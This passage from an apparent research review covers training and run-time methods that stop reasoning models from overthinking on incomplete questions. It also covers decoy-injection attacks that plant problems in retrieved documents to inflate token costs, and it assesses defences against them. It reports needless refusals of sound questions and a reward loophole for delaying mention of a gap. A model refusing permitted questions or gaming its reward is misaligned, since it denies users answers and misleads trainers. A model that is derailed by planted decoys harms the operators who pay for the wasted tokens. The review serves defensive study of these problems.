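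The researchers trained each configuration only once. They averaged results over three random seeds for generating responses, but this does not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The DeepSeek distillation's 36-point gain over plain training is too large to dismiss as chance, but Qwen3's 3-point gain over the version without a verdict could easily be noise.

### The cost on sound questions

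Before training, neither model declined a sound question. After Judge-Then-Solve training, the DeepSeek distillation declined 7.6% of them and Qwen3 declined 5.3%. Their reported shares of correct answers fell by 5.0 and 4.1 points, respectively. Most of the needless refusals seem to come from the warm-up. After that stage alone, Qwen3 declined 23% of sound questions, and reinforcement learning then eliminated most of those refusals.

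The loss of correct answers may be more than twice as large as these figures suggest. Gu and colleagues write that they excluded abstentions before judging correctness, so each accuracy figure would be a share of the questions the model attempted. That would explain why Qwen3, after the warm-up, answered 76.8% of sound questions but was correct on 89.0%, which is impossible if both are shares of all sound questions. If all the accuracy figures were calculated this way, the DeepSeek distillation went from answering 91.8% of all sound questions correctly to about 80% after training (86.8% of 92.4%), and Qwen3 went from 97.5% to about 88%.

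Gu and colleagues call the loss mild and argue that it is acceptable where an unsupported answer could do harm. They also report that correct answers per thousand tokens roughly doubled for the DeepSeek distillation and tripled for Qwen3. That ratio is a poor measure of quality, because a model that wrote a single token and was right 10% of the time would score about a hundred times higher than either.

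Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users leave something out. If a justified abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, then for the DeepSeek distillation Judge-Then-Solve beats plain training once about 9% of questions are incomplete, and for Qwen3 once about 23% are. If correctness covers only attempted questions, those thresholds rise to about 21% and 43%. They would be lower in medicine, where an invented answer can be much worse than an unnecessary refusal, and higher for an application whose users nearly always ask complete questions.

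The case for training is weaker still for Qwen3, because a prompt achieves nearly as much. When told to check for missing information, the untrained model abstained on 65.8% of incomplete questions and answered 94.0% of sound questions correctly. Judge-Then-Solve raised abstention by about 7 percentage points over the prompt, but it also shortened responses to incomplete questions from 960 tokens to 343. For the DeepSeek distillation, it raised abstention by about 36 points over the same prompt.

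### Gaps that appear partway through a solution

A verdict at the start works best when the gap is visible on a first reading, as in the pizza problem. Other questions look complete until someone tries to solve them. Suppose two coffees and four cakes cost $20, three coffees and six cakes cost $30, and the problem is to find the price of a coffee. Both facts mean that one coffee and two cakes cost $10, so a coffee could cost $2 or $6. A quick check would miss this because there are two facts for two unknown prices.

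A model that has written "answerable" would discover this only while solving. Under the Judge-Then-Solve reward, abstaining at that point contradicts the verdict and earns 1, while inventing a price earns about 2. The reward therefore discourages the model from reversing its verdict when it should stop.

The training questions come from Fan and colleagues' collection, and their gaps are often visible from the start. Gu and colleagues don't report separate results for gaps that emerge during the solution, so we don't know how much of a problem those gaps are. One remedy would be to let the model give a second verdict later in the trace and fully reward an abstention that follows it.

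### Penalising what comes after the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues do not prescribe where in the trace the model must judge the question. Their reward, SURE (short for "sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency"), depends on where the model first states that information is missing. If the trace has n sentences and sentence k is the first to do so, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

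Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises the share of the trace that comes after the model first mentions the gap. A separate model, Qwen3-30B, reads the finished trace one sentence at a time to find k.

| Response to an unanswerable question | n | k | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains after a long delay | 40 | 10 | 0.625 |
| Abstains soon after mentioning the gap | 12 | 10 | 0.917 |
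| Invents an answer after a long delay | 40 | 10 | 0.125 |
| Invents an answer soon after mentioning the gap | 12 | 10 | 0.417 |
| Abstains but mentions the gap only near the end | 40 | 38 | 0.975 |

The penalty is at most 0.5, which is also the reward for accuracy. A justified abstention therefore never receives a lower reward than an invented answer, however much the model writes before abstaining.

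The last row of the table shows a loophole. A model can raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, without writing any less. At n = 40 and k = 10, delaying the first mention by one sentence adds 0.0125 to the reward, while cutting one sentence from the end of the trace adds about 0.003. The initial incentive to delay the mention is therefore about four times as strong as the incentive to stop sooner.

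The models did not exploit this. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that the traces became shorter while k stayed in about the same place in the three 4-billion-parameter models and moved earlier in the 8-billion-parameter one. It is unclear why they did not exploit it. A model that habitually mentions a gap early may rarely delay mentioning it, so training has little opportunity to reinforce the delay. The runs also lasted only 50 to 200 training steps, and longer training could have a different result.

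The high reward for a late mention also protects genuine late discoveries. If a model finds only at sentence 38 that the two statements about coffee and cakes are equivalent, it can still abstain and keep nearly all of its reward. Judge-Then-Solve closes the loophole by fixing the verdict at the start, but it penalises these discoveries.

### What happens on answerable questions

An answerable question has no missing information to identify, so k needs a separate rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues set the penalty to zero if the judge finds no sentence about missing information in the first 1,000 tokens. A correct answer to an answerable question then earns the full reward of 1, no matter how long the trace is. A model also avoids the penalty if it first mentions missing information after 1,000 tokens.

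The penalty does apply if the model wrongly suspects that a sound question is incomplete. A correct answer gets a reward of only 0.625 if the model raises this doubt at sentence 10 of 40. The reward therefore discourages the model from writing "maybe the problem is incomplete", which it may do out of habit, but it also discourages legitimate checks in which the model suspects a gap, rereads the question and finds the fact it thought was missing.

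The judge's mistakes can also trigger the penalty. If it wrongly flags one ordinary sentence in eight, as its accuracy on hand-labelled sentences suggests, the first false flag would typically come around sentence 8. A correct solution of 40 sentences would then score about 0.6, and one of 20 sentences about 0.7. SURE would therefore accidentally penalise length to some extent on answerable questions. This may be one reason why traces on those questions shrank by about a third. The models may also have carried over the shorter style they learned on unanswerable questions.

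### SURE compared with simpler rewards

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained the same four models with two other rewards. One depends on accuracy alone. The other deducts 0.0001 for every token beyond the first 200 (512 for the largest model), so the reward for a typical trace of 1,261 tokens falls by only about 0.1. The prompt contained the same warning about missing information with all three rewards. The table gives average trace lengths and accuracy changes for all four models, but abstention rates for only the three smaller ones, on two groups of questions from AbstentionBench.

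| Training | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention, opinions and false premises | Abstention, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | – | 46% | 69% |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points | 73% | 85% |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points | 73% | 84% |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points | 61% | 77% |

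The simple length penalty produced by far the shortest traces but reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy-only training preserved accuracy but barely shortened the traces. SURE halved the length of traces on unanswerable questions, with about the same effect on accuracy as accuracy-only training.

SURE models abstained more than untrained models but less than those trained on accuracy alone. The improvement in abstention seems to come from rewarding correct abstentions, which all three rewards do, while SURE also shortens the traces. This comparison therefore does not support the paper's title, which attributes the improvement to efficient reasoning.

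SURE looks better if needless refusals are a major concern. On the same AbstentionBench questions, SURE raised accuracy on answerable questions by 2 points over the untrained models in the group with opinions and false premises, and left it unchanged on the rest. Accuracy-only training lowered it by 8 and 3 points, respectively. If abstention and accuracy count equally, accuracy-only training is still slightly ahead, but an operator that pays for every token might prefer SURE.

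The abstract gives the average gain in abstention as 14.7%, but the results give it as 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points. The 14.7% cannot be the same gain expressed as a relative increase, because that would be larger than 17.5%. The 17.5 figure follows a statement about all three rewards, so it may be their average, with 14.7 points being the gain for SURE alone. The other two rewards would then have gained about 19 points on average, which fits the detailed results, where both do better than SURE. Tsvilodub and colleagues do not explain the difference, so 14.7 points is the safer figure for SURE.

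Another comparison on GSM8K problems is hard to reconcile with the small loss of accuracy. At an earlier point in training, SURE versions of the three smaller models answered 92% to 95% of sound problems correctly, but the finished versions scored 72% to 76%. Abstention changed by 6 points or less, and in one model it fell. Either continued training made the models much worse at arithmetic, or the two sets of scores come from different questions. The second explanation seems more likely, because the main results show a drop of only 3 points.

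### Whether the models can still reason at length

Training for short traces could leave a model unable to reason carefully when a user needs it to. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by giving the smaller models the prompt that called the task very important. On answerable questions, SURE models added 134 tokens, untrained models added 160, and models trained with the simple length penalty added 91. The researchers conclude that the length penalty makes models less flexible.

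The length-penalty models normally use only 275 tokens on answerable questions, far fewer than SURE, so 91 more is an increase of about a third, compared with roughly a fifth for SURE. These percentages are approximate because the normal lengths also include the 8-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that the length-penalty models respond to the request at least as strongly as SURE does.

The prompt also shows that SURE does not eliminate runaway reasoning. When told that the task was important, SURE models added 354 tokens on unanswerable questions, while untrained models added 293 on the same questions. The SURE models' increase was more than twice as large as on answerable questions. The extra reasoning does not supply the missing information, so a user who stresses the importance of an incomplete question still mostly gets more wasted text.

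On 1,000 held-out questions, SURE training raised the abstention accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 79.4% to 83.4%, but the trained model still wrongly abstained on 18.4% of the answerable questions. Liu and colleagues' method of interrupting an untrained model at run time did worse on the same questions. Its abstention accuracy was 79.2%, and it wrongly abstained on 33.3% of the answerable ones.

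Neither paper compares Judge-Then-Solve with SURE, and their results can't show which is better. Gu and colleagues started from models with 14 and 30 billion parameters and no warning in the prompt, which left more room for improvement. Tsvilodub and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that had already received a warning. They say future work should compare SURE with supervised warm-up of the kind Gu and colleagues used. Training with SURE also takes 15% to 23% more GPU hours than training with the accuracy-only reward, largely because another model has to read the traces.

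### Stopping is not always the most useful response

Judge-Then-Solve gives full reward to any response that says the information is insufficient, and its judge does not check whether the stated reason is correct. The judge also counts a formula with variables as a failure to abstain. For the question about Kyle's book, a model that gave the original price as $19.50 / (1 − d), where d is the discount, would earn less than one that only said the information was insufficient, though the formula is more useful to the person asking.

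In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked the possible responses by usefulness. Their reward depends only on the type of final response, not on how the reasoning trace unfolds.

| Response to a question with a missing premise | Example for Kyle's book | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | "What was the discount?" | 1.0 |
| Gives a conditional answer | $19.50 / (1 − d) | 0.6 |
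| Abstains | "The price cannot be determined" | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming 25% off, $26" | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact without saying so | "$26" | −1.0 |

They trained models on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems lacked a premise, then tested them on 274 problems that people had verified as incomplete. A GPT-5 judge scored the responses using the same five categories. Qwen3-8B scored 51.7, compared with 48.7 after training with the simpler reward for "I don't know" from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 57.2, compared with 49.4. Accuracy on intact GSM8K problems was also higher than with the simpler reward. The smaller model reached 91.5%, compared with 88.0% with the simpler reward and 93.9% after training on answerable problems alone.

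The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since its reward and the test score use the same categories. The order in which the behaviours appeared is more informative. Abstention rose quickly early in training, while requests for information and conditional answers became more common only gradually. To give a conditional answer, the model must keep reasoning after it notices the gap and work out how the result depends on the missing fact. SURE would penalise that work, and Judge-Then-Solve would not allow it after a verdict of "unanswerable".

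## What can stop runaway reasoning at run time?

A company that rents a model from a provider usually cannot retrain it, but it can change the prompt, limit the output and check the documents that the model reads. Whoever runs the model can also interrupt its reasoning partway through. For incomplete questions asked in good faith, a short instruction achieves much of what training does. Researchers have tested defences against planted decoys far less, and the ones that reduced token use also came with more wrong answers.

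### Asking the model to check first

Gu and colleagues compared their training with a prompt that instructs the model to verify that it has all the necessary information before reasoning. If something is missing or ambiguous, the model should say so. Otherwise, it should answer in as few tokens as possible.

| | DeepSeek distillation, no instruction | With instruction | Qwen3, no instruction | With instruction |
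|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the gap | 54.7% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Noticed it but answered | 26.7% | 3.8% | 31.8% | 7.0% |
| Abstained | 18.6% | 52.7% | 21.1% | 65.8% |
| Tokens, incomplete questions | 2,606 | 715 | 2,839 | 960 |
| Tokens, sound questions | 1,687 | 1,047 | 2,659 | 1,440 |
| Correct on sound questions | 91.8% | 89.1% | 97.5% | 94.0% |

With the instruction, the models rarely answered a question they had identified as incomplete. They still failed to detect many gaps, especially the DeepSeek distillation, which missed more than two in five.

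The request for brevity explains part of the drop in length, since responses to sound questions also became 38% and 46% shorter. But responses to incomplete questions shrank more, by 73% and 66%, so both models now wrote less for incomplete questions than for sound ones. The request for brevity may also have caused the 3 to 4 point drop in accuracy on sound questions. Gu and colleagues did not test the two parts of the prompt separately.

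At GPT-5's prices, the instruction's 100 additional input tokens cost about a hundredth of a cent. The 1,900 output tokens it saves on an incomplete question would have cost about 1.9 cents.

Prompts don't work equally well everywhere. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised abstention on AbstentionBench with a carefully written system prompt, but argue that the prompt doesn't fix the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty. Liu and colleagues, who looked for signs of unanswerability in models' activations, gave all their models a similar instruction. Even with that instruction, the DeepSeek distillation that Gu and colleagues also used abstained on only 37% of the unanswerable competition problems in SUM, and a smaller Llama distillation on 17%.

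### Interrupting the trace

Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the instruction once the model seems to have detected the problem. Their method divides the trace into segments that end at a clause boundary or a word such as "wait". After each segment, the linear probe uses the activations to estimate whether the question is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the method inserts a warning that information may be missing, with a strict order to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything undefined or unstated. The method also makes the model finish early.

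The table compares ordinary responses with responses under this method. The last column covers UMWP, the 2024 collection of unanswerable school word problems, and the others cover SUM.

| Model | Abstained, SUM | Tokens, unanswerable | Correct, answerable | Abstained, UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% to 61% | 5,088 to 2,419 | 62.0% to 60.9% | 31% to 55% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% to 74% | 4,878 to 2,247 | 69.7% to 67.3% | 48% to 77% |
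| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% to 74% | 3,820 to 2,621 | 70.4% to 68.0% | 50% to 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% to 75% | 4,411 to 2,912 | 60.9% to 61.6% | 80% to 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% to 78% | 3,713 to 2,311 | 66.6% to 65.0% | 82% to 93% |

Most of the new abstentions seem well founded. On SUM, the models gave the correct reason in 84% to 88% of their abstentions, only slightly less often than without the method. The gains were smaller on UMWP, even for the Llama model, which had plenty of room to improve. The probe was trained on questions from SUM, so it may have partly learned features specific to that dataset.

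Accuracy on answerable questions fell in nine of the ten comparisons, though never by more than 2.5 points. These drops understate the number of needless refusals, because a model loses no accuracy by abstaining on an answerable question it would have got wrong. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the model wrongly abstained on a third of answerable questions.

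The inserted instruction is essential because a model forced to finish will often make up the missing fact unless reminded that it can abstain. When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction and kept only the early finish, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation left 21% of traces unfinished instead of 54%, but the share of invented answers rose from 25% to 35%. Invented answers also became more common in the other two models they tested this way.

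General methods for stopping early have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues tested one called Dynasor-CoT, which regularly prompts the model for an interim answer and stops the reasoning when the model gives the same answer three times in a row. It often saved more tokens than their own method, but abstention was lower in all five models, and accuracy on answerable SUM questions fell by up to 7 points.

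Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, monitor a different internal signal: attention, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets when a model chooses its next one. Their method, RADAR, measures how much of this weight goes to the user's prompt rather than the model's own output, and how similarly the model distributes it over words that appear in both. A small classifier uses changes in these measures to predict whether the trace will end normally, reconsider the same points without progress or get stuck in a loop.

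When missing-premise questions led to a loop, the classifier's estimated probability of trouble passed 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while the repetition began after about 4,450. RADAR can therefore intervene early by shifting the attention weights back towards the pattern of normal traces.

The intervention helped less than one might expect from the early warning. On inputs chosen to cause runaway reasoning, the average loop rate in five models fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. (The paper's conclusion gives the starting rate as 36.8%, but the five published rates average 37.0%.) All the rates are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests 125 prompts per model. Qwen3.6-27B's improvement of 2.4 points would then be three prompts. Accuracy on normal tasks fell by 0.8 points in one model and rose in the other four.

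False alarms are harder to assess because the average of 450 tokens includes only traces that later looped. With another attack, Recur, the classifier also predicted excessive reasoning for most prompts that failed to cause a loop. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can reason excessively without looping, and they give an example. The classifier may also have learned to recognise Recur's style, since its training data included that attack.

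Both methods require access to the model's internals, so providers and companies that run open models can use them, but customers of a closed model cannot. Liu and colleagues also tried a version without the probe. It asks the model for an interim answer and intervenes when the model replies "I don't know". This version raised abstention on SUM to 42% to 67% in three models, compared with 61% to 75% with the probe. Its user must still be able to pause the trace and add text to it.

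### Token caps, effort settings and spending limits

A token cap is a simpler way to control cost. If each output token costs c and the cap is L tokens, the output for one request costs at most c × L, whatever the input. At $10 per million tokens, a cap of 4,000 limits the cost to 4 cents, and a cap of 32,000 to 32 cents.

However, a cap limits useful reasoning as well as wasted reasoning. GPT-5 averaged about 3,600 reasoning tokens on FreshQA questions with a decoy, so a cap of 4,000 would do little against a typical attack. The same cap would cut off much legitimate work on hard mathematics, since unaltered competition problems took an average of nearly 12,000 tokens in the ReasoningBomb experiments. Caps are more useful for narrow applications. GPT-5 normally needed only 560 reasoning tokens on FreshQA, so a service that answers only such questions could set a limit of 1,500 and lose few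 good answers.

Kumar and colleagues warn that the operator may pay for an empty response if the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning. If the application automatically repeats failed requests, three retries raise the maximum cost to 4 × c × L.

The alternative is to demand an answer when the budget runs out, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest this would produce more invented answers to broken questions. Adding their instruction at that point might help, although they did not test it with a fixed budget.

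Some providers also let developers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, but o1 remained vulnerable to decoys even at low effort. Lower effort can also make answers to legitimate questions worse. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that shortening traces by adjusting the models' activations generally reduced accuracy. The exceptions were the easiest MATH-500 problems and general-knowledge exam questions, where traces could be considerably shorter with no loss of accuracy, so a low setting is a better choice for applications with easy questions.

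Spending limits cover many requests at once. Wang and colleagues, who developed the attack with broken logic, suggest that providers limit each user's tokens and adjust the limit to the estimated complexity of the requests. This would restrain someone who sends questions that cause long reasoning from a single account. It would do little against a decoy on a popular web page, because the extra tokens are spread over many honest users who each stay under the limit. A limit on the application's total spending would cover that case, but once the application reached it, the service would stop for everyone.

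### Filtering, paraphrasing and guardrails

Kumar and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against decoys in the MuSR stories. Some decoys were generic, and others were fitted to the story. Guardrails are separate programs that check an input for attacks before it reaches the model. Filtering uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to keep only the text relevant to the user's question. Paraphrasing uses a language model to rewrite the whole document.

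| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Correct answers | Kept to the user's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No decoy | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Guardrails | Generic | Same as no defence | Same | Same |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Fitted | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted | 820 | 40% | 100% |

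None of the three guardrails (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard) flagged the attack. They check for attempts to make a model break its rules or produce harmful content, and a decoy is a harmless mathematics problem. Kumar and colleagues think a purpose-built detector could flag a decoy because the decoy does not fit the surrounding text, but they did not build one.

Kumar and colleagues write that a language model filter effectively removes the decoys, but generic decoys still produced more than 3,000 reasoning tokens after filtering, and none of the answers addressed the user's question, possibly because GPT-4o kept the decoy and discarded the story. Filtering eliminated the additional reasoning from fitted decoys, but only 30% of the answers were correct, according to the paper's table. The figure in the text is 40%, but 30% is more likely to be right because Kumar and colleagues also describe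 the loss as roughly half of the original 60%.

Paraphrasing seems to work better than the paper implies when it describes existing defences as largely ineffective. With generic decoys, it reduced reasoning from 3,710 tokens to 250, and accuracy was 10 points lower than without an attack. With fitted decoys, the model used about 1.5 times its normal number of tokens.

These accuracy figures are too uncertain to rank the defences. They are all multiples of 10%, so the test may have used as few as ten questions, and it is hard to see why a decoy would raise accuracy from 60% to 100%. Kumar and colleagues also give no results for filtering or paraphrasing a clean document, so we can't tell how much the defences themselves reduce accuracy. The model used less than half its normal reasoning on paraphrased stories with generic decoys, which may mean that the paraphrasing also removed details it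 needed.

Rewriting documents can cost more than the attack. A FreshQA input contains about 7,500 tokens, so rewriting it at the same length would cost 7.5 cents at GPT-5's output price, while a decoy adds about 3 cents. A model at a tenth of the price would add about 0.8 cents to every request, including those without a decoy, so rewriting would save money only if more than about a quarter of requests contained one. A company could reduce the cost by storing and reusing the rewritten pages.

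### Monitoring for decoys and budgeting by the question

Kumar and colleagues propose two further defences that they did not test. One is to monitor the reasoning trace with a smaller model or simple rules. This could work because the model solves the decoy openly in its trace, even when the final answer does not mention it. The monitor would have to read the trace as the model writes it, because by the end the model has already used the tokens. Customers who cannot see the trace would have to rely on the provider to monitor it.

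The other proposal is to set the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, so that an attacker who controls only the document could not raise it. But the question is often not enough to judge how much work the task needs. "Who is the murderer?" could be asked about a simple story or a complicated one, and fixing a bug may take one line or a day's work, depending on the code. The budget would therefore sometimes be too small for honest requests.

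It may also be possible to spot an attack before the model starts writing. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* describes a linear predictor that estimates the length of a reasoning trace from the model's activations on the question. It forecast much longer traces for questions altered by an overthinking attack than for the originals. The researchers suggest sending such questions to a cheaper model, but they tested only the forecast. A hard but legitimate question would also get a high forecast, so the predictor can't tell whether a question is malicious.

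### Which defence suits which attack

The measures for honest questions should help most against attacks that use broken logic, because those problems also lack a valid answer. The evidence is indirect, because Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested their methods on questions that researchers had made unanswerable, not on problems an attacker had selected for long responses.

Long but solvable puzzles call for token caps and limits on each account, since the user has asked for the work and the puzzle isn't missing any information. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who developed ReasoningBomb, also suggest that providers keep a database of prompts that have caused long reasoning and reuse stored calculations when a similar one arrives. Reusing them would save only the work of reading the prompt, which is a tiny part of the computation when the response is hundreds of times as long. The database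 might be more useful if the provider gave matching prompts a lower token cap.

Decoys are different because both the user's question and the planted problem have an answer. A model that checks for missing information would correctly find that nothing is missing, and could then start on the decoy. To avoid this, it would have to judge whether the planted task is relevant to the request. This is an inference from how the attack works, as neither the prompt nor the two monitoring methods has been tested on decoys in these studies.

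Models can sometimes make that judgement, as o3 did in Zhu and colleagues' programming tests. An instruction to treat retrieved text only as reference material would be an easy way to encourage this, but Kumar and colleagues did not include one in their comparison of defences. Such an instruction would also be too strict for coding agents, which must follow the legitimate instructions in a skill file while ignoring any decoy in it.
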